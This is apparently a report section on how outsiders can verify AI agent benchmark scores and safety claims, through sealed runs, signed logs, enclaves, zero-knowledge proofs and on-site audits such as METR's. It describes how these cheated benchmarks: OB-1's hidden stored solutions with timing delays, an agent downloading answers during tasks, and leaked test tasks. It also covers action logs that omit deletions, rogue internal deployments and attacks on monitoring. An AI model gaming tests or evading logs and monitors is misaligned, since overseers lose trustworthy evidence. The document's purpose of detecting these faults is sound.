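
### Permission to keep testing

Black-box testing also depends on the company leaving the tester's account open. AI companies' terms of use generally forbid attempts to get around safeguards and let the company suspend people who try. Jailbreak tests count as such attempts even when they are done for research, and an automatic filter has little information to tell a researcher from an attacker.

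A tester can see that an account has been suspended, but might not notice a switch to stricter refusal rules, which OpenAI says Astra can apply to users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. This safeguard is sensible, but a tester who sends hundreds of dangerous-looking prompts might trigger it. They would then be measuring the stricter version, and could report that the product is safer than it is for a new user.

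ARC Prize avoids some of these difficulties by working with the companies. It signs confidentiality agreements where needed and builds relationships with their researchers and leaders. Under its policy, sponsors can't withhold or delay results, and ARC Prize publishes them no later than 30 days after a model's public release. A critic the company dislikes is unlikely to get such an arrangement, and testers who have one may worry about losing it, especially if their findings are unflattering.

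Researchers have therefore proposed a safe harbour, an idea from computer security. The company would promise not to sue or suspend people who test its products in good faith and follow published rules, such as protecting users' data and reporting serious flaws before making them public. If the company decides who is acting in good faith, it can still shut out its critics, so an independent body would have to approve testers in advance or hear appeals against suspensions.

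Several companies already promise not to take legal action against people who report ordinary security flaws under their rules, and some pay for reports of jailbreaks. But the company sets the scope of these programmes and can still close a tester's account. A safe harbour that also protected accounts would have little downside for a company in the case of ARC-style capability tests. The objection to protecting accounts is stronger for tests of safeguards against biological or cyber attacks, because anyone planning an attack could claim to be testing, and approval in advance seems hard to avoid.

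Some agents have no public interface for outsiders to test. Before Astra's release, OpenAI's staff used agents based on it inside the company, under monitoring that could alert people to stop a run. Outsiders had no account to test with during that period, so any claim about how those agents behaved rested on the company's own records.

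## Letting evaluators run software they may not read

A company can keep its scaffold secret and still give an evaluator a hard-to-read version to run on their own machines with their own tasks. Sealed access like this would work even for agents that have no public interface, and it would let the evaluator set the time limits and the number of attempts. Other fields have used similar arrangements for years.

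### Three working examples

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face-recognition software without seeing its source code. NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021) requires developers to submit their algorithms as compiled libraries, files that computers can run but people can't easily read. Each library must accept a fixed set of commands so that NIST can run every entry the same way. The developer encrypts the file to keep it private and signs it so that NIST can confirm who sent it.

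NIST runs the library on its own computers, using images that it withholds from the developers. It promises to protect the software as a business secret and to use it only for the agreed test, or for a rerun if someone later finds an error. In exchange, developers give up control over the results. They can't enter anonymously, and NIST publishes every result under the organisation's name. They can withdraw without leaving a record only until NIST receives the software, which prevents a company from waiting for its score and then quietly withdrawing if it is poor.

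In December 2019 NIST published results for 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers, tested on about 18 million photographs of 8.5 million people. When deciding whether two photographs showed the same person, many algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white faces. NIST found this without reading any code, and few vendors would have published it themselves.

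In one of NIST's fingerprint tests, the software converts each print into an encoding that only its maker can interpret, then compares two encodings and returns a similarity score. NIST can still measure accuracy as long as it knows which prints came from the same finger. An evaluator could likewise ignore an agent's encrypted reasoning and grade only the finished work.

The French certification agency cascad has the reverse problem, because its reviewers can read the code but the data are confidential. Economists often use tax or company records that they may not share, so a journal can't rerun their analysis. The author sends cascad the paper and the code. A reviewer gets access to the secure system that holds the data, runs the code there and compares the output with the paper's tables. The journal then gets a certificate stating how closely they matched.

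Such reruns are worthwhile even when authors act in good faith. In 2024, cascad's founders, Christophe Pérignon and Christophe Hurlin, and their colleagues reported on more than 1,000 results that 168 research teams had obtained from the same financial data. Rerunning the teams' own code gave exactly the same result only 52% of the time.

TIRA is a platform for shared tasks, competitions in which research teams work on the same problem, such as detecting plagiarism. Teams submit software instead of answers. TIRA runs it on hidden test data with the internet connection cut. The organisers check the output before releasing any of it, since a program could copy the test data into its results or error messages.

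| Example | Who runs the software | Who holds the test data | Who sees the raw output | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | NIST | NIST | NIST | Every result, with the developer's name |
| cascad | A cascad reviewer | The data provider | The reviewer | A certificate |
| TIRA | The platform | The organisers | The organisers first | Scores |

### A sealed run of an agent

For an agent, a sealed run could have five steps:

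1. The company packs the scaffold into a container, a bundle of a program and everything it needs to run. It states the version, the settings and the score it expects.
2. The evaluator starts the container on an isolated machine. The only connection to the outside is a relay, run by the evaluator, that passes requests to the model.
3. The evaluator supplies the tasks and starts each one on a clean machine, with fixed limits on time and cost.
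4. The evaluator copies out the finished work and marks it where the scaffold can't reach the tests.
5. The evaluator publishes the score with the version, date, number of attempts and cost, whether or not the company likes the result.

Much of the software for this already exists. Kapoor and colleagues built the system behind HAL so that an agent needs only one function, which takes a task and returns an answer. The system starts a container or virtual machine for each task, enforces the time limit, copies out the results and deletes the machine. None of this requires anyone to read the function. But HAL's logging depends on the agent calling models through common software libraries, so with a closed scaffold the evaluator would have to record the traffic at the relay.

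RSI-Bench already does something similar on a small scale. Entrants write a scaffold, and the benchmark's own program reruns it on 20 hidden tasks under fixed budgets.

Evaluators who run the agent themselves can prevent some simple faults. In 2025 the company OpenBlock submitted a score for its coding agent OB-1 to Terminal-Bench after changing the tasks' time limits. OpenBlock said it hadn't known this was against the rules, and OB-1 came first again when the company reran it with the correct limits (Terminal-Bench, 2025). Another entrant, Pilot, uploaded each task's test files along with its agent, which its developer said was an accident. An evaluator who sets the time limits and keeps the test files separate from the agent doesn't have to decide whether such explanations are true.

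Sealed runs could also help verify safety claims, such as a claim that an agent rarely deletes files it should leave alone. An evaluator who controls the machine can record from outside the container which files the agent opens, changes or deletes, instead of relying on the scaffold's own log. This is better evidence than a customer can usually get.

Sealing would protect a scaffold less than it protects face-recognition software, though, because much of a scaffold's value is in its prompts. These are ordinary text, and anyone who runs the relay can read them unless the company encrypts them. The company would therefore rely largely on the evaluator's promise of confidentiality, as NIST's vendors do. A secure enclave, a part of a processor that the machine's owner can't read, could add a technical barrier.

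A sealed run, like ARC Prize's early evaluation of o3, may also test a version that customers never get. NIST doesn't require the software it tests to be in use or on sale, and a scaffold developer could likewise submit a special version.

### What breaks when the software is an agent

The software that NIST tests is self-contained, while most agents depend on a model that the company won't hand over. If the scaffold calls the model through the company's API, every task goes to the company's servers. The evaluator, like ARC Prize, then needs a promise that the company won't keep the tasks, or has to treat them as used after one run. The company could also move part of the scaffold, such as the retries, onto its servers, where the evaluator's limits don't apply. Running the model inside an enclave would solve both problems, but the company would have to trust the enclave to protect its most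 valuable asset.

A sealed scaffold is also fragile because it depends on an API. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, it dropped a setting that many scaffolds used, and Kapoor and colleagues report that developers had to update their code before they could test the new models. An evaluator can repair an open scaffold but has to send a sealed one back to its developer. A service that passes requests to several providers may also run the same model at different numerical precision from one call to the next. A stored scaffold becomes useless once the company withdraws the model.

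Evaluators must decide whether to give an agent network access. An agent that books flights needs websites, and a coding agent may need to download software, but an open connection also lets agents look up answers. On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which an agent came across the correct answer online, though some agents chose not to use it. Cutting the connection doesn't always prevent this. The model developer Poolside reports in its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) that answers to all four agent benchmarks it used could be looked up, either through web search or in solutions left in the history of the code that came with the tasks. Poolside removed the history before running its own tests.

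The locked environment can also make an honest agent fail. In its 2026 revision, Terminal-Bench found eight tasks whose resource limits were too tight for at least one valid solution to finish reliably. Some tasks were also too sensitive to network and security settings, which a sealed run changes. On three of HAL's benchmarks, roughly 40% of failed tasks involved an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file. An evaluator who can't read the scaffold will find it harder to tell such failures from the agent's own mistakes, so the company should get a chance to fix installation problems before the scored run.

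Cost limits how often anyone can do this. Running one agent cost an average of $13 on the cheapest HAL benchmark and more than $450 on the most expensive. The team skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on that benchmark because it expected a bill of about $20,000. The spending limits on ordinary accounts can also be too low. Anthropic's default limit was $5,000 a month, even at its highest tier.

### Scores that repeat and are still wrong

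Rerunning a scaffold, like rerunning research code, repeats any mistake that inflated the original score, such as including the test answers in the scaffold.

This happened by accident with τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. Its official code included a "few-shot" agent, which shows the model worked examples before each task. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1,000 running this agent on the airline tasks with several models. They then discovered that the file of examples contained tasks from the test, and discarded the results. HAL's page for *TAU-bench Airline* records that the results were removed from the leaderboard in December 2025. The same page marks a score as "verified" when HAL's team has reproduced it. Anyone who reran the few-shot agent could have reproduced its scores too, even though the leaked test tasks made them meaningless.

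OB-1's second problem was deliberate. In March 2026 it ranked first on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard. In *How to Achieve #1 on Terminal Bench*, Monk Z (2026) describes unpacking the published software and finding recordings of successful runs for 48 of the benchmark's tasks. Monk Z works on a competing agent, but Terminal-Bench confirms that OB-1 stored solutions and that OpenBlock apologised publicly after OB-1's removal from the leaderboard.

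The setting that named the model also contained a disguised code, which identified the task and made the scaffold use a recording. The scaffold prompted the model to read the recording and use it as a guide. This made the work much faster, so the scaffold added a delay at the end to make each run take 0.8 to 1.5 times as long as the recorded one. An evaluator who ran OB-1 on the same tasks with OpenBlock's settings would probably have got the same high score at a believable speed. Requiring one setting for all tasks would have disabled this version of the trick, but a scaffold could just as easily identify a task from its text.

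Stored solutions can raise a score a great deal. If a scaffold has working solutions for a share *s* of the tasks, and the agent solves a share *q* of the others by itself, then

score = *s* + (1 − *s*)*q*

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, so 48 solutions cover 54% of them. An agent that could solve 60% of such tasks on its own would score about 82% with those solutions.

In a third case, the answers came from outside the scaffold. The coding agent ForgeCode starts each task by writing a file of notes. In several trials, it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in the notes. Terminal-Bench changed the scores for those trials to zero. A sealed run without a network connection would have prevented this, but it would not have detected the answers stored in OB-1 and the τ-bench agent.

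The scoring can also be faulty. In the ComtradeBench study, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues gave the benchmark's original scorer a set of invented trade records and the correct set. Both received 0.987 out of 1. The scorer checked the format and the accompanying report but never compared the records with the right answers, a flaw that repeated sealed runs would not have exposed.

### New tasks, transcripts and a trusted reader

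The best check for stored answers is to run the sealed agent on tasks written after the company handed it over. NIST's vendors can't pack the answers into their software because they have never seen the images. The agent in the example above would score about 82% on the public tasks and 60% on new ones of equal difficulty. The evaluator needs enough tasks to detect this gap, since a score of 60% on 20 tasks has a standard error of 11 points. The tasks have to be new as well as secret. Entrants to RSI-Bench aren't told which 20 tasks it uses, but they come from the public Terminal-Bench 2.0, so a collection like OB-1's could include some of them.

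Transcripts can reveal leaks that a score can't. Kapoor and colleagues found the τ-bench leak by having a language model search the agents' transcripts for signs of cheating and other faults. People checked a sample of the faults other than cheating that the model flagged, and agreed with it in 87% to 100% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The researchers didn't measure how many problems the model missed. Terminal-Bench now requires a transcript for every successful trial and plans to have an AI judge read them all. NIST suggests that this kind of analysis may become more important in agent evaluation.

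A complete transcript of an OB-1 run would have shown the model opening the recording. In one of the recordings, the agent mentions that it has a "reference trajectory". But the scaffold writes the transcript, so a dishonest developer could leave that step out. The evaluator's own records of model traffic and opened files are more trustworthy.

Even an accurate transcript may not show where an answer came from. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) tested 180 successful Terminal-Bench runs, checking whether the benchmark's grader gave the same result again, whether the agent had computed its answer, whether its final report was true, and whether it got similar scores in five repeats. Only 42.2% of the runs passed all four checks, mostly because results changed between repeats. The method can't detect an invented answer if the agent writes a program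 that prints it, because the answer then looks computed. An agent with a stored solution might also pass the repeat test more easily than one working honestly, since it can follow the same solution every time.

Publishing transcripts lets other people find errors, but it also reveals the tasks. HAL encrypts the transcripts it publishes and provides instructions for decrypting them, which may keep them out of automatically collected training data. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) thanks HAL's maintainers for confirming three of its findings on their archive and adding notices to the leaderboard. A company is unlikely to allow transcripts from a closed scaffold to be published, because they can reveal the scaffold's prompts.

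The alternative is to let one trusted person read the code. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for audits, in which part of the audit team sees the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. A reader would have caught OB-1 quickly, because the recordings were in a folder called "trajectories" with files named after the tasks. To catch the τ-bench agent, the reader would have had to compare its examples with the test set, which a simple program can do. ForgeCode is harder to catch, because code that writes a file of notes looks harmless until the agent fills the file with a solution.

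The reader would also have to decide what counts as an answer. Besides the recordings, OB-1 had eight guides to particular kinds of task. One was a reference for a programming game, which might pass as ordinary expert knowledge, while another gave the exact attack string recommended for getting past a filter in one of the tasks. The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), which sets benchmarks for database systems, prohibits "benchmark specials", features that improve the benchmark result but not performance in real use. For the TPC's main benchmarks, a company must have an independent auditor approve its result before publishing it, along with a detailed description of the system. The reader could apply the rule against benchmark specials to a scaffold by asking whether each guide would help ordinary customers.

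Reading a million lines of code is slow, and it can't reveal answers that the model memorised in training. An evaluator should therefore start by running the sealed agent on both the public tasks and new ones. If the two sets are equally hard and the scores are close, stored answers can't explain much of the published score, and the company has a good case for keeping its code private. If the agent does much worse on the new tasks, the evaluator has a specific reason to ask for someone to read the code.

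## Signed records and cryptographic proofs of a run

After a sealed run, everyone else has to trust the evaluator's account of what happened. Cryptography can reduce that reliance by letting a developer publish a record that ties a score to one exact version of an agent. Anyone can check the record without seeing the agent's code.

The procedure uses two standard tools. A hash is a short string computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the string, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same one. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a private key can attach to a message, but that anyone can check with the matching public key. Together they allow four steps:

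1. Before the run, the developer publishes a hash of the scaffold, the model's weights and the settings. This commits the developer to one version without revealing it.
2. The agent works through the tasks under an observer, a program or device that the developer does not control. The observer recomputes the hashes and records the output.
3. An independent service signs the record.
4. Anyone can check the signature and compare the hashes in the record with the published ones.

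If the developer later changes a digit of the score or a line of the scaffold, the check fails. If an auditor or a court gets access to the code, they can use the hash to confirm whether it is the version that produced the score. Observing the run is the hard part, because the developer usually owns the computer it runs on.

### An observer on the developer's machine

In *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, Keita and Homan (2026) want authors to submit such a record with every paper that reports experiments. "Nonrepudiable", a computer security term, here means that authors can't alter or deny what their computation produced.

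They set six requirements. The observer must not change the computation or read the experiment's data. The record must link the reported numbers to one particular run, with signs of real work such as processor use. Any later change to the record must be detectable. Someone other than the author must hold the signing key, and anyone must be able to verify the record without trusting the author.

Their own implementation, K-Veritas, is started by authors together with their experiment. It hashes the source files before and after the run, captures everything the experiment prints, and samples processor, memory and graphics chip use every second. At the end it reduces these records to a single hash and sends only that hash to the signing service. Authors can withhold files from the published bundle while keeping their hashes in the record, as a company with a closed scaffold would need to do.

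One public record covers 2 hours and 23 minutes of training a small language model, with 7,200 hardware samples. Another covers a 1.8-second evaluation, which K-Veritas marks as too short to judge whether the hardware activity fits the result. Agents that use a hosted model would probably cause a similar problem however long they ran, because the scaffold mostly waits for a remote server and does little computation on its own machine.

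The mathematical guarantee is strong but narrow:

chance that an altered record passes ≤ chance of forging the signature + chance of finding two records with the same hash

Both chances are practically zero. K-Veritas therefore detects edits made to the numbers or logs after the run, and it can flag a crude fake that involved no real computation. But the guarantee holds only if the observer's original record was true. Keita and Homan acknowledge that someone who tampers with the operating system or firmware can give the observer false readings. The signing service can't detect this because it receives only a hash. Anyone who stole the signing key could also produce valid records for invented results.

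Keita and Homan reply that K-Veritas would still make cheating harder. Cheating now requires only a text editor. With K-Veritas, it would require either real computation or a compromised operating system. That is a serious obstacle for most academic authors, but a much smaller one for an AI company whose engineers maintain the operating systems on its own servers.

### Runs that nobody observed

A developer can also mislead people without falsifying anything, by running an agent many times and publishing the best result. K-Veritas makes this harder. As soon as a run under the observer ends, K-Veritas registers it with the signing service, even if the run failed or the author interrupted it. The final record gives the number of runs and how many the author kept, but it does not include runs made entirely outside the observer.

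How much this matters depends on what the developer gains from the hidden runs. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, and the developer privately runs it 20 times. The best run will typically score about 69%. If the developer then has to repeat it under the observer, the new score will probably fall back to around 60%, because luck doesn't carry over. (It would carry over if the developer could repeat the lucky run exactly, which hosted models seldom allow.)

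A developer can use hidden runs to find prompts and limits that happen to suit the public tasks, carry those settings over to the observed run, and start the observer only when it expects a good score. Keita and Homan suggest that publishing the plan in advance would help. As with sealed runs, a stronger remedy is for an outsider to supply new tasks after the developer publishes the hash.

### A log of the agent's actions

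Safety claims need a record of what the agent did as well as its score. K-Veritas can log an agent's actions for this purpose. At the start, the signing service signs a list of the kinds of action to record, such as tool calls, file writes and messages. The software then ties each entry to the one before it:

link *j* = Hash(entry *j*, link *j* − 1)

The service signs the last link in the chain of log entries. If anyone changes, removes or moves an entry, the later links no longer match, and a verifier can see where the mismatch begins. To prevent gaps, the software has to write each entry before the action it records takes effect, because telling the agent to keep its own log would not be enough.

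The guarantee covers only the actions on the list. If the list includes the agent's file-editing tool but not its command shell, the agent could delete a file with a shell command and leave a valid log that shows no deletions. A company that wants to prove its agent rarely deletes files therefore has to show that the log covers every way the agent could delete one.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave, a shielded part of a processor, encrypts its memory to protect the run from the machine's owner. It can also sign a statement identifying the software it loaded, using a key the owner can't extract.

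*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol for a company and an auditor who don't trust each other. An enclave starts from published software and creates an encryption key, and the hardware signs a statement covering both. After checking the statement, the company sends its encrypted model and the auditor sends the encrypted test. The enclave runs the test and publishes only the overall result, with an attestation that links it to the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. Customers can later use the model in another enclave, which loads the weights only if their hash matches the audited model's.

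The team built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with a compressed version of the open model Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters). Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without one, and $0.12 on a graphics chip (GPU). The enclave roughly doubled the cost, and most of the remaining gap with the GPU came from using ordinary processors. The paper reports an overhead of 21.7 times compared with a GPU, but that figure is for ordinary processors without an enclave. By the paper's own prices, the enclave cost 48 times as much as the GPU. The team expects an overhead of about 5 times on GPUs that support enclaves.

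*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting on verifying AI development, describes current enclaves as typically impractical for the most powerful models because their weights take up several terabytes. Enclaves also provide limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, a particular concern when the developer owns the building that houses them.

Everyone involved must also trust the hardware's maker, which in the prototype is Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues point out that the parties could repeat the test on hardware from several makers and let readers choose which attestation to believe. But then a flaw in any one of the enclaves could leak the model.

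A scaffold would be much easier to protect than a frontier model. Even Codex, with its million lines of code, takes up little memory and doesn't need a GPU. An enclave could run the scaffold, count its retries and attest to its hash. But if the scaffold sends requests to a model on the company's ordinary servers, the enclave can't confirm which model answers.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, could confirm which model answered. Here, the statement would be that weights with a certain hash produced a certain output.

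South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, used such proofs to evaluate private models. The company publishes a hash of the weights, runs the model on a test and generates a proof for each answer. Readers check the proofs and calculate the score themselves. The company can instead combine everything into one proof that reveals only the score, but then readers can't search the answers for other faults, such as lower face recognition accuracy for some groups.

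Generating proofs is slow, so South and colleagues suggest that companies deliver answers immediately and prove them later, or only when a customer challenges one. If a company secretly used a cheaper model for 5% of its answers, 60 random challenges would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of those answers.

The language models in that study were small and in the style of GPT-2. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still described the best zero-knowledge methods as thousands of times slower than running the model.

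In November, Anthropic released FlashProve, a much faster prototype it built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way for customers to check that a response came from the model they were promised. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token.

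*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve can prove about 110 tokens per second on one GPU. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026).

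| | Attestable Audits | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 8 billion parameters, compressed | 400 billion parameters |
| Speed | 1.8 tokens per second | 110 tokens per second |
| Overhead compared with ordinary GPU use | 48 times the price | 72 to 94 times the GPU time |
| What readers must trust | The hardware maker and its keys | The cryptography and the checking software |

Enclaves will probably continue to have lower overhead than FlashProve wherever the model fits inside one, especially if GPU support brings that overhead down to 5 times. FlashProve, however, doesn't require anyone to trust a hardware maker. Anthropic also wrote its main security guarantees as machine-checked proofs in the language Lean. But Pogorelec notes that the company does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

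FlashProve can't yet handle most agents. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) lists a limit of 1,024 tokens per request, which an agent's standing instructions and tool definitions could use up before the user's request appears. Without the limit, cost would be the main obstacle. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in its cheaper scaffold on SWE-Bench Pro V2. At 110 tokens per second, one GPU would need more than three hours to generate proofs for that many tokens, and the proofs would fill about 24 gigabytes. Longer contexts also need more computation per token, so the real figures would be higher. A company could afford to prove a sample of benchmark runs, but hardly every customer's runs.

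A proof of this kind covers the model but not the scaffold. A scaffold could request twenty answers, each with a valid proof, and show the user only the best one. Checking a whole agent would therefore require an enclave to attest to the scaffold and a proof for each of the model's responses.

### Grading the evidence

Few companies will do all this soon, so it helps to know how much weaker the simpler records are. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades audit evidence from 0 to 3 by who could have altered it without detection.

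| Grade | Type of record | Tampering that becomes detectable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account | None |
| 1 | Logs that the provider controls | The agent changes its record |
| 2 | Signed logs with an outside witness | The operator or provider changes the record after signing |
| 3 | Records from an enclave or, as the technique matures, a proof of the model's output | The provider invents the record before signing |

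K-Veritas fits grade 2, because a determined developer could still feed it false readings before the service signs anything. Attestable Audits reaches grade 3 for a single evaluation. Even grade 3 evidence fails if an attacker compromises the enclave or its signing key.

An audit gets the grade of the weakest record its conclusion depends on. Suppose a company runs its scaffold in an enclave but handles retries on its own servers and keeps only ordinary logs of them. A claim that the agent solved each task on its first attempt has grade 1 evidence, however well the enclave protects the rest.

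Ghanem and Al-Bander also built a mathematical model of how many faults an audit would catch. Its parameters are assumed, not measured, so the exact percentages mean little. Moving from grade 2 to grade 3 evidence made no difference at first, because none of the four faults in the model involved inventing a record before signing it. When they added that fault, no audit with evidence below grade 3 caught it. Whether enclaves are worth the cost therefore depends on whether a company might fabricate its own results.

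A record can earn a high grade and still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a verification company that examined 3,413 public addresses and found 74 cases in which its software had stopped reading at exactly its limit of about 8 megabytes. Such a reading has a correct hash and anyone can sign it, but the reading covers only the beginning of the file. Ghanem and Al-Bander want each record to state whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what the auditor excluded and why. For an agent benchmark, the record would list any tasks the developer dropped. Without that list, an authentic record might cover 90 tasks out of 100 and omit ten on which the agent crashed.

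### Authentic records that still mislead

Cryptography can't make a bad test valid. The τ-bench agent whose worked examples included test tasks could have had a flawless signed record, and so could OB-1 with its stored solutions, because both actually produced their scores. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) similarly points out that a proof for a single answer will pass if the model computed it correctly, even if the answer is confident and false.

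A record also applies only to the version with that hash, and any edit produces a completely different hash, whether it corrects a spelling mistake in a prompt or removes a safeguard. After each update, the company would have to repeat the test or persuade an auditor that the old result still holds. Customers would also need an attestation with each session to know which version they were using.

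Even a single version can behave differently for different users. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* discusses a feature that Anthropic disclosed in its June 2026 system card for Fable. The product would silently perform worse if a classifier detected that someone was using the model to develop frontier language models, which the terms of service prohibited. A benchmark of ordinary programming tasks might never trigger the classifier, and the signed score would then be accurate for most customers but not for those it flagged. To cover this, a company would have to include the classifier and its rules in the published hash and record whether the test triggered the classifier.

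## Auditors working inside the company

A signed record covers only what its designers chose to log. An auditor who works inside the company can read the scaffold, search old logs, and ask an engineer why a number changed or which runs the company left out of a published table. METR, the nonprofit that compared its own scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, has done a lot of this work since 2025. With its findings, it often publishes the terms of the audit, including who paid and who could delete passages, so outsiders can judge how independent the auditor was.

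### From reading drafts to working on site

In 2025 Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), the company shared drafts of its report with and without redactions, along with other material, which let METR compare what the public would read with what Anthropic had written. METR also warned that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to manipulate the review.

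In March 2026 METR reviewed the sabotage report for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, again with the unredacted text, and judged that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly. In May METR was much more critical of another report, in which Anthropic had assessed the risks of AI automating its research, partly by surveying staff about how they used its models. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. It objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

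A report can keep most of its evidence private without blacking out any passages. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions in that report, but the report relied heavily on private test suites, internal monitoring and the survey, and Anthropic published only summaries of the results. METR had seen some of this evidence through other projects, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

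Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot that METR ran in February and March 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning, and information on how staff used and monitored AI. METR investigated whether the companies' internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start small ones but lacked the means to make them highly robust. A tester with a public account could not have investigated this, because they would have had neither access to the internal models nor information about the monitoring.

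METR has also sent people into companies to attack their safeguards. Its *Updates* page lists two such exercises, each lasting three weeks. In the first, which METR reported in March 2026, a staff member looked for weaknesses in some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. In the second, reported in October, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI. The testers found new vulnerabilities in both exercises, in software that outsiders could neither read nor use.

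Sometimes an evaluator gets much less to work with. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one staff member. METR also had ten business days of API access, with visible reasoning, to run a few tests of its own.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's longest published account of work inside a single company is about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary by the news site Bot Mutiny, describes the arrangement. The work ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and took the equivalent of 2.5 full-time METR staff. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, but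 Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

The data went well beyond what a customer or benchmark tester sees. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes METR's list of it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The list includes measurements from two stages of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models, the company's own analyses of the speed-up, and forecasts for a future model.

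*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models and that Anthropic could decline individual requests for information, but that METR still got more access than it expected. An auditor in this position can learn what the company has measured, but relies on the company to have measured it properly. Artifact reviewers who log in to the authors' own machine have a similar problem.

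METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by Epoch AI that combines many benchmark scores into one number. The speed-up compares two rates of improvement:

speed-up = (index points gained per year since October 2025) / (index points gained per year from March 2024 to October 2025)

METR estimates that in the past year Anthropic made 1.9 years' worth of progress at the old rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

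The confidence interval does not cover every source of uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analysis choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Many of the benchmarks are also close to saturation, which makes further improvement harder to measure. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

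Access to internal data changed the result. METR could date each model by when most Anthropic employees gained access, so its timeline includes models that the company never released. Including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, a figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The internal models make that argument much harder to defend.

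METR also had to judge how much of the speed-up came from AI, and guesses that most of it did, perhaps 80%, with substantial uncertainty. Other factors probably influenced the start of the acceleration in late 2025, but METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

Press coverage omitted some of these qualifications. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's estimate covers benchmark performance on well-specified tasks, and METR considers the link to wider real-world ability uncertain.

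### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the right to disclose that information had been redacted and whether its findings depended significantly on it. The assessment states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold confidential details that could help other AI developers move faster.

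METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The effect of the redactions differs by question.

| Question | What readers got | What stayed private |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are the models improving? | The AECI estimate and its interval | Key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress |
| How much of the speed-up comes from AI? | METR's guess of perhaps 80% | The main reasons for it |
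| Will the speed-up continue? | General conclusions | Details of bottlenecks and forecasts |

Readers can examine METR's argument on the first question, though they cannot check all the data. On the other two, they get little more than a conclusion. According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

METR also explains that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. Publishing the evidence might not have settled the matter, but it would have let other experts suggest interpretations that both groups had missed, which is most useful when evidence is ambiguous.

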